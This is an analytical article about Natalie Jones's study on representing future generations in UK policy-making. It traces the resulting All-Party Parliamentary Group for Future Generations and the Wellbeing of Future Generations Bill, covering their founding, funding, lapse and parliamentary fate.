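# Natalie Jones and the UK All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

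## Why did Natalie Jones propose a parliamentary group for future generations?

Natalie Jones is an international lawyer from New Zealand. As a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, she led a study of how the British state could represent people not yet born. The study's first recommendation was an All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for future generations, and such a group registered in October 2017. Before Cambridge, Jones studied physics and law at the University of Canterbury and clerked for judges at the High Court of New Zealand. According to Hughes Hall, the Cambridge college where she is a by-fellow, her doctorate dealt with the self-determination of peoples and their participation in intergovernmental organisations.

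The thesis and the study both concern people who lack a say in decisions that affect them. Jones told the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law, in *Dr Natalie Jones*, that her legal research grew out of the 2013 UN climate conference, where she was a youth delegate and saw farmers, trade unionists and Indigenous peoples trying to influence talks between governments. Her interest in future generations came through climate activism and then a student society. In a Future of Life Institute profile, *Natalie Jones*, she described leading the research project within Future of Sentience, a Cambridge society affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the university's centre for research on threats to human survival. She later held a postdoctoral post at CSER. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's page *Natalie Jones*, she now works there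 as a policy advisor on the phase-out of oil and gas production.

An APPG is an informal group of MPs and peers who share an interest in a subject. The rulebook in force when the group began, the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015), required each APPG to admit any member of either House, to elect at least four officers, including one from the governing party and one from the main opposition, and to meet at least twice a year. An outside organisation could act as the secretariat, running the group's events, research and membership. The rules are now tighter. PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024) reported that, since March 2024, an APPG must have exactly four officers and at least 20 members. APPGs can invite ministers to speak, publish reports and campaign, but they have no formal powers. The 2015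 guide warned them against presenting themselves in a way that might cause confusion with select committees, the official bodies through which Parliament scrutinises government. Lancaster University's *Work with All-Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs)* cautions researchers that the "inquiries" some APPGs hold carry less weight than official ones. Given these limits, and the size of the problem that concerned Jones and her co-authors, their choice of an APPG needs some explanation.

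### The argument for representation

*Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018) appeared in the journal *Futures*. Jones and her colleagues had first presented the study at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk in 2016, and they later reprinted it as a chapter of the collection *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024).

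Jones and her co-authors use "global catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of an event that would kill about a tenth of humanity or do comparable damage. An existential risk is the worst kind of catastrophic risk, one that would end human civilisation or lead to human extinction. They regard nuclear war and pandemics, which could come in any given year, as fairly well understood. They are more worried by risks that are unlikely today but will become more likely, including catastrophic climate change and the effects of new technologies: synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial intelligence.

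Governments neglect such risks partly because of short-termism, the tendency to favour concerns that fall within the electoral cycle over later ones. People not yet born cannot vote, so a minister who ignores them loses nothing at the next election. The other reason is economic, because a country that reduces a global risk bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. Britain has less than one per cent of the world's population, so if it paid for a measure that made an engineered pandemic less likely everywhere, more than 99 per cent of the living people it protected would be in other countries, and most of the remaining benefit would go to people not yet born. A measure can therefore be worth far more to humanity than it costs and still look like a bad bargain to each government that might pay for it. Jones and colleagues expect this market failure whichever party is in office.

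These arguments support reform only if the interests of future people count, which Jones and her co-authors assume. They acknowledge the best-known difficulty with this assumption, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1984: present choices affect which people will exist, so it is hard to say that a policy has wronged someone who would never have been born without it. They reply only that several theories of intergenerational justice support the assumption. Judging by *All parties for tomorrow* (2018), a summary by the British charity the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD), they went further in an earlier version of the study. There they argued directly for the rights of future generations, partly on the ground that technological and moral change may create new rights that people alive today ought to make it possible to fulfil. Leaving this argument out does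 little harm in a paper about parliamentary machinery, since few politicians publicly deny that they owe something to future generations.

The diagnosis of short-termism was not new in 2018, and it remains common. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, traces weak climate policy to the same electoral incentives. Jones and her co-authors applied the diagnosis in a new way. Earlier proposals for representing future generations had mostly concerned climate change, resource depletion and the loss of species. In their view, nobody had worked out what representation should look like when the danger came from technology, or had worked it out fully for the United Kingdom.

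### Six institutions, and what became of them

To find a workable design, Jones and her co-authors compared six bodies that governments or parliaments had already set up. They judged success by whether a body influenced decisions, whether it made public discussion of the long term livelier, and whether it survived. They admit that the first criterion is vague. In practice their argument relies mostly on survival, the only one of the three that anyone can check from dates alone. The table follows their descriptions and gives dates as of the paper's publication.

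| Body | Years | Position | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: Committee for the Future | 1993– | Standing committee of 17 MPs | Research, advice, education |
| Israel: Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Organ of parliament under a non-party commissioner | Advice, initiating bills, effective veto |
| Scotland: Future Forum | 2005– | Company at arm's length from the parliament that funds it | Research, advice, education |
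| Hungary: Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Independent of government, elected by parliament | Investigating complaints, legal enforcement |
| Singapore: Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009– | Inside the Prime Minister's Office | Research, advice, education |
| Wales: Commissioner for Future Generations | 2016– | Independent of government | Research, recommendations that the authors call binding |

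The sharpest contrast is between Israel and Finland. Israel's commissioner could comment on any bill that affected future generations across 12 policy areas, including technology, and the notes to the founding law specifically mentioned genetic engineering. None of the other five bodies came as close to having an existential-risk mandate. The commissioner also had what Jones and colleagues call an effective veto over legislation. After one five-year term, the Knesset, Israel's parliament, appointed no successor. Members complained about the body's cost and said it had too much authority to interfere in their work. Finland's committee has no power over legislation. It studies the future, assesses the effects of technology and responds to a report on the country's prospects that the prime minister commissions every four years. Yet the government has tended to adopt the committee's responses,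 and the committee had outlasted every other body in the sample.

The word "veto" deserves a closer look, because so much hangs on it. The translated law in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016) contains no right to block a bill. It obliges committee chairmen to invite the commissioner to debates and to allow "reasonable time" for collecting data and preparing an opinion. A commissioner who kept asking for time could hold a bill up, and that was the whole of the power. FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes the first and only commissioner as saying that its use risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", so that it was a rare event, and then an informal one behind the scenes. (The power to initiate bills is doubtful as well. The Knesset's introduction to the law mentions it, but the clauses themselves list only assessments, reports and advice.)

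If a seldom-used power of delay was enough to turn legislators against the commission, they tolerate even less than the paper suggests, and the case for starting without powers is stronger. But one member's complaint, which FDSD also quotes, was that an "external party" had set itself up to judge what was morally good and bad, and so deprived elected members of their role. That objection would apply to a purely advisory office too, but not to Finland's committee, whose members are themselves elected, in proportion to the parties' strength in parliament. Because the two bodies differed in both power and membership, comparing them cannot show which difference decided their fates. The paper does credit the Finnish membership with giving the committee political weight and informal ways to intervene. The ambiguity does little to weaken the paper's case for an APPG, which resembles the Finnish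 committee in both respects.

Hungary's commissioner for future generations is their other example of a body with too much power too early. The commissioner, who had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental or conservation law, investigated citizens' complaints, pursued more than 200 substantive cases a year and could demand, with police backing, an end to activity that damaged the environment. Then the right-wing Fidesz party came to office and drafted a new constitution, which merged four separate commissioners into one post and left the one for future generations with a much smaller mandate and budget. Jones and her co-authors think it likely that the commissioner's interventions against private and government interests had created pressure for this. They may have, but the merger also included three commissioners with quite different subjects, so resentment of this one can hardly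 be the full explanation.

The remaining three cases show less about the institutions' power than about their circumstances. Singapore's centre trains civil servants to plan for several possible futures and to watch for "weak signals" of unlikely but large events, a method well suited to catastrophic risk. The centre also works for a government whose party had then ruled for half a century and had little reason to fear the next election. Scotland's forum organised more than 100 events between 2011 and 2016, but the authors found their effect on policy hard to assess. The Welsh commissioner, who oversees the sustainability duties of 44 public bodies, had been in post too briefly to assess. The authors attribute the creation of that office to cross-party support and to Welsh politicians' wish to distinguish themselves from English ones.

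Britain provided a seventh case, which the paper treats as background. The Sustainable Development Commission advised the government and often disagreed with it. The commission had no independent basis in statute, and in 2010 the government announced its abolition with little difficulty. A statute would not have made such a body safe either, because the UK Parliament can repeal any law and cannot bind its successors. Reformers in a country with an entrenched constitution might hope to protect a guardian from the next majority, but in Britain its survival depends on the parties' continued tolerance.

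Jones and colleagues therefore conclude that a new British institution should have no substantive powers, at least initially. It should monitor legislation, gather research, advise the government and raise public awareness of the issue, and it should have cross-party support.

### Seven recommendations, and three rejected ideas

The paper ends with seven recommendations:

1. MPs and peers should form an APPG on future generations.
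2. Parliament should pass a law obliging the government to describe the long-term risks of each of its bills in the explanatory notes that accompany it.
3. Research institutes and think-tanks that study the future should set up a joint expert panel with a mandate to influence policy.
4. If Parliament ever passes a British Bill of Rights, which was under discussion at the time, the bill should include intergenerational rights.
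5. In the longer term, Parliament should create a joint committee of MPs and peers to check every government bill against the rights and interests of future generations, on the model of the existing Joint Committee on Human Rights.
6. Any institution for future generations should have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology alongside environmental ones.
7. Civil society should mobilise cross-party support for these measures.

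Jones and her co-authors put the APPG first largely because it was the easiest of their proposals to achieve. A joint committee needs a change to Parliament's standing orders, and the bill of rights was a distant prospect. By their count, an APPG needs ten interested parliamentarians, though the guide then in force required only four officers and five members present at the election. They also expected an APPG to help members who disagree with their party on a subject make it respectable to discuss within the party, since cross-party agreement makes the subject look like a shared concern instead of one side's cause. Charities and campaigners would gain a route into Parliament. They suggested that CSER or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute might support the group, much as a futures research centre at the University of Turku supports the Finnish committee. CSER later explained that an APPG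 has direct access to political decisions and remains independent of the government.

This openness to outsiders carries a risk. The paper notes without alarm that even commercial interests can use APPGs to lobby. *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), a report by the House of Commons Committee on Standards, called the groups a valuable part of Parliament's work but warned that companies and hostile foreign states could use them to buy access. A university secretariat is some way from what the committee feared, but in both cases outsiders supply the staff and, with them, many of the ideas.

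The joint committee was the ultimate goal, and the idea later appeared in the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. FDSD welcomed the plan as an extension of its own proposal for a House of Lords committee. Britain still has no such body. In March 2026, a coalition of civil society organisations was calling for a Parliamentary Committee for the Future, according to the UK Youth Climate Coalition's *Giving Youth a Voice in Our Future* (2026).

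Jones and her colleagues also rejected three alternatives. The philosopher Rupert Read had proposed a third house of Parliament made up of "Guardians", citizens picked by lot like jurors, who could veto new laws that threatened the basic needs of future people and force a review of old ones. Jones and her colleagues thought this unworkable because bodies with a veto had not lasted, and they shared another critic's doubts about selection by lot. They rejected an annual day of debate in the House of Commons as tokenism that could breed complacency. They also decided against a Royal Commission, an advisory inquiry that the government appoints in the name of the Crown, because most commissions take up a single issue and report within two to four years. This last argument is the weakest of the three, since they themselves mention the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which lasted 40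 years and had considerable influence. By their own test of survival, it did better than any of the six bodies they studied.

### Does the argument hold?

The evidence covers only six bodies, and just two of them had strong powers and did not last. Their powers were not the only reason to end them, since Israel had a tight budget and Hungary had a new constitution. Jones and her co-authors warn that their conclusions are specific to the United Kingdom, and England in particular, because attitudes to the long term vary between societies. The same caution applies to their evidence, since four of the six bodies are foreign and the other two belong to Scotland and Wales, whose devolved legislatures have narrower powers than the Parliament at Westminster. Finland, for example, had a long tradition of futures research before it had a committee, and Britain had no tradition quite like it.

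Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies*, tested the claim about power more systematically. Rose examined eight "guardians", offices whose members serve as experts rather than politicians, and scored each one's formal powers out of 21. The two most powerful, Hungary's commissioner (19) and Israel's (15), both closed. Those closures support the claim by Jones and her co-authors, but the weakest of the eight, a French council that scored 6, also closed. So did Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, while a Maltese guardian with the same low score as the Commission survives. Most offices with middling scores lasted, including the Welsh commissioner, which scored 12. Every closure came close to a change of government. Rose concludes that guardians do best with moderate powers, a firm basis in law and some mutual dependence with politicians.

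If weakness does not protect an institution, an APPG looks less safe than the paper implies. It has no basis in law, and under the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' guide it lapsed two months after each general election unless members met again and elected officers. However, Rose's eight cases include no body of serving parliamentarians, and among the 25 institutions in Rose (2024), *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, governments dismantled expert guardians most often. An APPG also gives ministers little reason to get rid of it, because it costs the Treasury next to nothing and cannot obstruct a bill. It is more likely to end through neglect, when the members who care about it retire or lose their seats.

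A harder objection, which Jones and colleagues raise themselves, is that such an institution may not be useful. Protecting future generations would take "massive, transformational change", but politicians will not tolerate an institution strong enough to bring that about, and those they will tolerate may be too weak to protect anyone. Rose's wider survey supports the concern about weakness: most such bodies can voice the interests of future people but can do little when governments ignore them. On whether all their own recommendations might be insufficient, Jones and colleagues answer "Perhaps", but they argue that "some representation is better than none" and that a small step may provide a foundation for more radical change.

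The defence assumes that a weak body does not take the place of a stronger one, but it might. Politicians who have joined a group for future generations can feel that they have dealt with the matter, and Jones and her co-authors rejected an annual debate because of the same risk of complacency. They could answer, with some justice, that a group meets all year and can press for more, as a single day cannot. However, none of their six case studies describes a weak institution that later acquired real powers. The best precedent, which they do not use, is the interim Commissioner for Sustainable Futures that Wales had from 2011 to 2015, before the present office began work backed by an act of the Welsh assembly. According to the paper, Welsh politicians legislated partly because the UK government's closure of the Sustainable Development Commission had shown them how easily a body without a statute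 could disappear.

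## How was the group founded, and what part did Jones play?

Jones co-wrote the study whose first recommendation was to create the group. In 2016 CSER helped to create the Future of Sentience Society, and that year society members Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan presented their findings at CSER's conference. By early 2017 they had a version titled *Rights and Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policymaking*. The group registered in October 2017 and launched publicly on 22 January 2018. The journal version of the study followed in *Futures* on 1 February, under a slightly shorter title.

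The fullest account of the months in between comes from Sam Hilton, then a civil servant, who later ran the group's secretariat. Hilton (2021) names two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, as the founders in *A little bit of funding goes a long way*, a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), a collection on policy and philanthropy. In the summer of 2017, Stokes and Jones asked their contacts in the policy world for introductions to MPs. They also approached Hilton, who doubts having been much help. CSER attributes the research to the Future of Sentience Society alone, but Hilton says a second student society, the Wilberforce Society, also contributed.

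Stokes was not an author of the paper, and Hilton does not mention O'Brien or Ryan in connection with the lobbying. Jones was therefore the main link between the paper and the group's founding, but not the only one, since O'Brien appears in CSER's photograph of the group's team. The photograph also shows Jones, Stokes, another colleague named Beth Barnes, the CSER researchers Simon Beard and Julius Weitzdörfer, and Lord Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER.

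### The first officers

The inaugural meeting elected four officers. Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, became chair, and Bambos Charalambous, a Labour MP first elected that year, became vice chair. The other two officers were Rees and Cheryl Gillan, a Conservative MP.

Rees told the meeting that most children born now will be alive in the 22nd century, and that even medieval governments seemed to plan further ahead than modern ones. Beard spoke about technologies such as artificial intelligence, whose development people can influence now even though their full potential may not be known for years. Developers were already debating how to make them safe, and Beard wanted regulators to learn from that debate. Weitzdörfer described CSER's work on environmental regulation and disaster planning. All three speakers came from CSER, so the group's first discussion closely followed the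 centre's research.

CSER announced that, as far as it knew, this was the first such group founded by parliamentarians, since governments or civil society had taken the lead elsewhere. At most, that is true of the formal founding. Only MPs and peers can form an APPG, but two students had sought out the ones who formed this group, and a university centre supported the effort. Finland also had a committee of MPs that had already been working for 24 years.

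Lord John Bird, who founded the magazine *The Big Issue*, is often described as a co-founder of the group. He was not one of its first officers, and CSER did not name him in its report of the inaugural meeting or its announcement of the launch. He may have been among the 17 MPs and peers who had joined Zeichner by January 2018. According to Hilton's chapter for Cargill and John, by March 2019 Bird was co-chair and Charalambous had replaced Zeichner as chair. FDSD still named Zeichner as chair in April 2018 and mentioned no co-chair, so both changes probably came in the next 11 months. The earliest official page to give Bird the title is probably UK Parliament's *Lords debates policymaking and future generations* (2019), on a debate that he proposed that June.

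The confusion is understandable because Bird started the campaign for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. In *We must look to the long-term*, a March 2020 PoliticsHome article, Charalambous credited the campaign to "my co-chair, Lord Bird" and said the group had agreed to support it officially only the month before.

### The launch and the student secretariat

Hilton remembers about 40 people at the launch, in a wood-panelled room in Parliament that should have held no more than 30. Stokes and Jones announced the group from the front. In the statement that CSER released, Jones, as co-coordinator of the secretariat, acknowledged that politicians had many urgent issues to deal with but warned that they might not give equally important long-term issues high enough priority. "Future generations have neither a voice nor a vote," she said, adding that the group was working to change that. The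 statement condenses the paper's electoral argument but does not mention the catastrophes the paper discusses. According to CSER, the students wrote in the Huffington Post a week later that the group would focus on "extreme technological risks".

Two of the evening's speakers were sceptical of the method. The fullest report of their speeches is *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*, by Angus Hanton, a co-founder of the Intergenerational Foundation, which campaigns for fairness between generations. According to Hanton, Rees thought that change was unlikely to begin with politicians and would need a large public movement, like those for gay rights and racial equality. David Runciman, then head of Cambridge's politics department, thought that seeking consensus would fail: "This has to be contentious". Agreement between parties was part of an APPG's appeal for Jones and her co-authors.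 If Runciman was right, the group would have to avoid the most important decisions to keep its broad membership.

Other speakers put more faith in law and moral duty. Marcel Szabó, a former Hungarian ombudsman for future generations, argued that legal systems can do much to protect people not yet born. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, a member of the House of Lords who supported the group, argued that modern politics focuses on the rights of the living and has lost the older language of duty. Hanton noticed that nobody mentioned housing, pensions or public debt, the usual subjects of disputes between the old and the young. He thought this was deliberate, because the group wanted to speak for future generations rather than for today's young people.

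FDSD's *New APPG for Cross-Party Dialogue on Future Generations* (2017) listed the students' plans as speaker events, roundtables, briefings on catastrophic risks and a network linking parliamentarians with academics and industry. By April 2018 the secretariat had also informally supported FDSD's proposal for a House of Lords committee for future generations. CSER hosted the secretariat, and Julia Hotz, a Cambridge graduate student, was its media coordinator, according to HuffPost's *Julia Hotz*.

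Over the next year the group held an event about every three months. Many outside guests came, but few parliamentarians did. Membership rose from 18 at the launch to 23 in March 2019. Most of this account comes from Hilton, who was writing for a book about philanthropy to show how much a small grant can achieve, and a weak starting point suits that argument. The membership figures still support the impression of slow growth, because the first one comes from CSER rather than Hilton. Hilton also gives the students credit, because Stokes had built good relationships with several parliamentarians, including Charalambous and Bird, who both later led large parts of the group's work.

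### Jones's part

The outline of Jones's role is well documented. She was first author of the study, one of the two coordinators CSER listed as contacts for the new group, and one of the two students who presented the study to Parliament. CSER's profile of Jones describes her as a co-founder, and in her Future of Life Institute profile she mentions "starting and running" the group. Hanton, who had no stake in the credit, described the students as "led by Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones".

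CSER, Hanton and Hilton all name Jones and Stokes together, and none of them says which of the two did what, such as who recruited Zeichner or who organised which event. Nor do they say when Jones left. Hilton describes both students as short of time in 2018 because of exams and academic deadlines, but names only Stokes as the secretariat in March 2019, so Jones may have stepped back first. Stokes had at least an equal part in running the group, and CSER gave it a base and access to Rees, so it was not Jones's creation alone.

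In CSER's *Dr Natalie Jones, Research Associate*, Jones recalls that coordinating the group brought her into contact with the centre's scholars before she joined them.

### Paid staff and their funders

With Hilton's encouragement, Stokes and Jones looked for a grant to pay someone to run the group. They raised £28,000 through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the use of evidence to do as much good as possible, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports work on threats to human survival. Hilton had not expected to take the job but was available by the time the students were hiring. In late 2018 they chose Hilton and Caroline Baylon, a researcher on cybersecurity and foresight, to succeed them.

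The two took over in March 2019. All the group's best-known work came after then, including its part in the campaign for the bill and its inquiry into long-term policy-making. The table is mostly based on Sam Hilton's December 2025 retrospective.

| Period | Secretariat | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 to March 2019 | Stokes and Jones, with other students and volunteers | Launch, quarterly events |
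| March 2019 to January 2021 | Hilton four days a week, Baylon one; Natasha Brian full time from spring 2020 | The inquiry, risk management, the bill |
| February 2021 to March 2022 | Brian full time, Hilton and Baylon one day a week each | The bill, a scheme to check new laws for long-term effects |
| April 2022 to January 2024 | Baylon, full time from about November 2022, with some early help from Hilton | Foresight, defence, Ukraine |
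| January 2024 to October 2025 | Nobody | None |
| From November 2025 | Baylon | Events, foresight with the Ukrainian Parliament |

The secretariat stayed small, costing about £38,000 up to the spring of 2020 and £63,500 from June 2020 to June 2021, when it had the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, name the effective altruism movement's Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders for the second period. According to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $250,000 by June 2022, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $60,000. In *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, the charity Founders Pledge also lists the group among organisations that have received money from its network of entrepreneurs.

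Money was short at important moments. Hilton tried but failed to raise enough to expand the group's policy research. In February 2021 Hilton accepted another job and cut back to one day a week with the group. When Brian resigned in March 2022, Baylon agreed to leave her job and take over most of the work.

When Baylon became the main organiser, the group turned towards defence, scenario planning and Ukraine. Hilton had worked on nuclear safety policy as a civil servant and had founded Effective Altruism London. Baylon had led work on cybersecurity at the think-tank Chatham House and studied armed conflict, according to APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*. The group's largest project under her was a set of scenarios for Ukraine in 2040, published in June 2023 after six months of work and more than ten workshops. According to the APPG for Future Generations, the Ukrainian Parliament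 planned to test some of its policies against them. Planning 17 years ahead is long-term by most governments' standards, but it is some distance from the British institution Jones and her co-authors had wanted, which would speak for people not yet born.

Charalambous chaired the group both before and after this turn, so a change of chair cannot explain it. The secretariat acknowledged on its web page that it set the agenda with the group's parliamentary members, and stressed that funders did not. In a retrospective, Hilton attributed even more influence to the staff, writing that the switch to Baylon had "a big effect" on the topics and that, for a time, donors from the effective altruism movement may have paid for work that did not closely match their interests. Hilton and Baylon were open about who they were and who paid them, but replacing one organiser still changed the group's direction.

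### Lapse and revival

By 2023 the group was planning research and events on large language models, cybersecurity in AI systems and autonomous weapons, as well as a sister group in the European Parliament, according to *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a Founders Pledge page recommending the group to donors. In early 2024 Baylon went to the United States because of a family emergency. The group lacked the steady funding to hire a replacement, and it lost its registration in March 2024.

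Hilton puts this down to the missing secretariat: "When a project is run by one person it is not robust". The explanation is plausible but incomplete. An APPG does not need an outside secretariat, and the group had 108 MPs and peers as members in June 2021. A few of them could have held the required meetings and kept up the registration themselves. Hilton does not mention the stricter rules on officers and membership that took effect that March, which made the task harder. The group had evidently come to depend on a single employee. It was therefore absent for the general election of July 2024 and for the first 16 months of the new Parliament. Hilton understands that the charity platform Giving What We Can redirected some donations meant for the secretariat to a fund of its own.

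Baylon began to rebuild the group in mid-2025. It registered again and resumed its events that November, and in December it held a joint event with a cross-party foresight group in the Ukrainian Parliament. Hilton, who has now left the project, reports that the revived group has new officers but does not name them.

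## What would the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill have done, and how far did it get?

The Bill would have required British public bodies to assess the effects of their decisions at least 25 years ahead, and created a commission that could take them to court. Lord Bird introduced the first version in October 2019, seven months after Jones and Stokes handed over the group's secretariat. The House of Lords passed a later version in February 2022, but it ran out of time in the House of Commons.

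The bill was a private member's bill, which UK Parliament's *Lords debates private members' bills* (2021) defines as one introduced by an individual member rather than the government. Such bills must pass the same stages as any other, but the government controls most of the Commons timetable, so a bill that ministers dislike usually runs out of time without a vote. Brian and Hilton describe private members' bills as "mostly campaigning devices" that rarely become law.

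### The main parts

Bird modelled the Bill on a Welsh act of 2015. The most developed version dates from May 2021, and Bird (2021), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* went through it clause by clause. The Bill's central principle was that public bodies should meet present needs without leaving later generations less able to meet theirs.

The government would first consult the public on a set of national wellbeing goals. It would then choose indicators and milestones for measuring progress, and report on them every year. Each public body would set its own objectives to serve the goals. The duties would cover government departments, and private companies when carrying out public functions, but not Parliament or matters devolved to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

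A body proposing a change in policy or spending would have to publish a "future generations impact assessment" covering at least 25 years, or explain why it needed none. If the assessment found harm to the body's wellbeing objectives, the body would have to say how it would reduce that harm. It would also have to report each year what share of its budget went on prevention, and give reasons if the share had not risen.

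The bill would have required the government to publish a "futures and forecasting report" within a year of each general election or change of prime minister. The report would have assessed risks over at least 25 years, including unlikely but severe ones, and set out plans for managing them. According to Bird, the existing National Risk Register covered only the next two years. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, would have advised the Treasury on the risks in the report.

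A joint committee of six MPs and six peers would examine bills and propose amendments. One minister in each department would promote the interests of future generations. The most powerful new body would be the Future Generations Commission. Its members would be experts and young people from different parts of the United Kingdom, and they would serve for seven years. When the Commission made a recommendation, a public body would have to take all reasonable steps to follow it or explain why not. After six months the Commission could investigate, and if it found a failure it could ask a court to order the body to comply. Members of the public could also sue, and courts could impose fines.

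Bird estimated that the Commission would cost about £2 million a year and the joint committee £486,000. He gave no figure for the duties on public bodies, because the cost would depend on their existing staff and expertise. Since those duties applied to every change of policy, they might well have cost more than everything else in the Bill.

### One policy under the Bill

Suppose the health department wants to save £50 million a year by running down its stockpile of protective equipment for pandemics. Under the Bill, the department would already have wellbeing objectives, and the latest futures report would probably list pandemics among the main risks. The department would have to publish an assessment of how the smaller stockpile could affect people over the next 25 years. If the assessment showed harm, the department would also have to publish a plan to limit it. The cut would probably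 reduce the department's share of preventative spending, which it would have to explain in its next budget report.

Running down a stockpile needs no legislation, so the joint committee would have no bill to amend, though it could hold an inquiry. The Commission could recommend keeping the equipment. The department could refuse if it published a good reason, but it would then risk an investigation and a court case. A judge could easily check whether the department had published an assessment, but would find it much harder to decide whether a saving now was worth a greater danger in 20 years, which is the kind of choice voters expect ministers to make.

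The result would also depend on the Treasury's discount rate, which the Bill left unchanged. The Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising policies, discounts future benefits at a standard rate of 3.5 per cent a year, so a benefit worth £1,000 in 25 years counts as £1,000 ÷ 1.035²⁵, or about £420, today. The Labour peer Lord Whitty raised the problem in the Lords debate of March 2020, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020), an online copy of the official record. He was right that a department could look 25 years ahead, as the Bill required, and still give effects that far off little weight. But he exaggerated when he said that a benefit 20 years away shrank almost to nothing, since at this rate it keeps half its value.

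### Passage through Parliament

The October 2019 version lapsed with the December general election, and Bird introduced a second version in January 2020. The *Big Issue* campaigned for it as "Today for Tomorrow". Geraghty (2020), in *Future Generations Bill is “the start of a movement”*, reported that 72 MPs, including all the main party leaders, had taken the magazine's pledge to future generations. The pledge evidently did not commit them to the Bill's text, because a month later the government declined to support the Bill "as it stands".

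Lord True, the minister who gave this answer, had reservations about the weight placed on a single commissioner, the role of the courts, the creation of a new public body and the effect on companies. The 2020 version would have made medium-sized and large companies report on how their activities affected the wellbeing goals. The 2021 redraft dropped that duty, which removed his objection about companies, and replaced the commissioner with a commission, which softened his objection about relying on one person. It kept the new public body and the role of the courts.

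In May 2021 the redraft came first in the ballot that decides which Lords bills receive priority. Thirty-six peers spoke in the debate on 25 June, most of them in favour. The same week Simon Fell, a Conservative MP and vice-chair of the group, introduced a version in the Commons. The Big Issue announced that week that the Commons second reading would be on 10 September, but Fell's version did not become law. In the Lords, several supporters had asked for changes to Bird's version, but nobody tabled an amendment, so in November peers skipped the committee stage, where they would have examined the clauses in detail.

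The Lords passed the Bill on 4 February 2022. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22* gives 6 May as the date for its second reading in the Commons, but the Bill fell when the parliamentary session ended on 28 April. Bird reintroduced it that July, and Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2022-23* lists that version as no longer before Parliament. The Lords vote was a limited victory, since ministers who opposed the Bill could let it through there and rely on the Commons timetable to stop it.

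### Bird's team and the secretariat

Brian and Hilton say Bird and his team at the *Big Issue* led the campaign. The secretariat spent about a quarter of its staff time on the campaign between June 2020 and June 2021. By their account, the secretariat contributed significantly to the direction and strategy of the redraft, which aimed to appeal to a Parliament with a large Conservative majority. It also introduced Fell to the campaign manager and wrote articles for Fell and Bird to publish. In January 2021 it helped run a "Wellbeing Week", in which 66 MPs from eight parties attended short sessions with the Bill's young supporters.

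Bird's words fit this division of labour. In the final Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022), he called the group "sterling" but thanked his office for having "led me on this".

Bird also set up an unofficial Future Generations Commission in 2021, with advice from the secretariat, to do some of the work the Bill would have given a statutory commission. According to the Big Issue, it had an expert and a young person for each of the four nations, including Sophie Howe, then the Welsh commissioner, and the philosopher Roman Krznaric. It had no legal powers. By October 2021, before the Lords had passed the Bill, Brian and Hilton were suggesting that the group focus less on the Bill in its current form and seek smaller changes in the same direction.

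### Critics and replies

The government mainly argued that the existing arrangements were good enough. In the June 2021 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), True said that concern for the future was already part of policy-making and that the Green Book told officials to consider the social value of spending. He feared that a commission would let departments "off the hook" by doing their thinking for them. The Attorney General's office gave a similar answer to a letter the secretariat had organised.

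Lord Bourne, a Conservative supporter of the Bill, replied that two senior civil servants had told his committee that week that governments had always been committed to prevention and long-term planning. He asked why, then, the country was in its present situation. He recalled that a pandemic exercise in 2016 had found too few ventilators and that the government had then done nothing. This is good evidence against the existing arrangements, but it supports only part of the Bill. Officials had foreseen the shortage, so another forecast would have added little. A duty to publish a plan, and a commission to follow up on it, might have helped more.

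Apart from the minister, three peers spoke against the Bill, all of them Conservatives. Lord Moylan called it "avowedly anti-democratic" because it assumed that voters could not be trusted with the future. He said earlier generations had built sewers and railways without such a law. Lord Bird answered that the state had been forced to rescue the railways. Lord Shipley, a Liberal Democrat, made the more relevant point that the Bill would help people understand the effects of a decision. Impact assessments would do that, but the commission could also ask a judge to overrule a minister. Lord True worried that commission members appointed for seven years might "embed a particular view of the future", when Parliament exists to debate different ones. The Bill partly addressed this by giving the joint committee a role in appointing them.

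Lord Flight argued that the largest shocks, such as Covid, take everyone by surprise. Lord Lilley objected to binding future Parliaments, a weak point since any of them could have repealed the law. His stronger argument was that climate policy already makes poor people today pay to benefit descendants who will be far richer. Whitty had questioned the assumption behind this a year earlier, arguing that economic growth alone would not give later generations the means to cope with climate change and the loss of species. The Bill left the question of how much people today owe future generations to the consultation on goals and the judgement of each public body.

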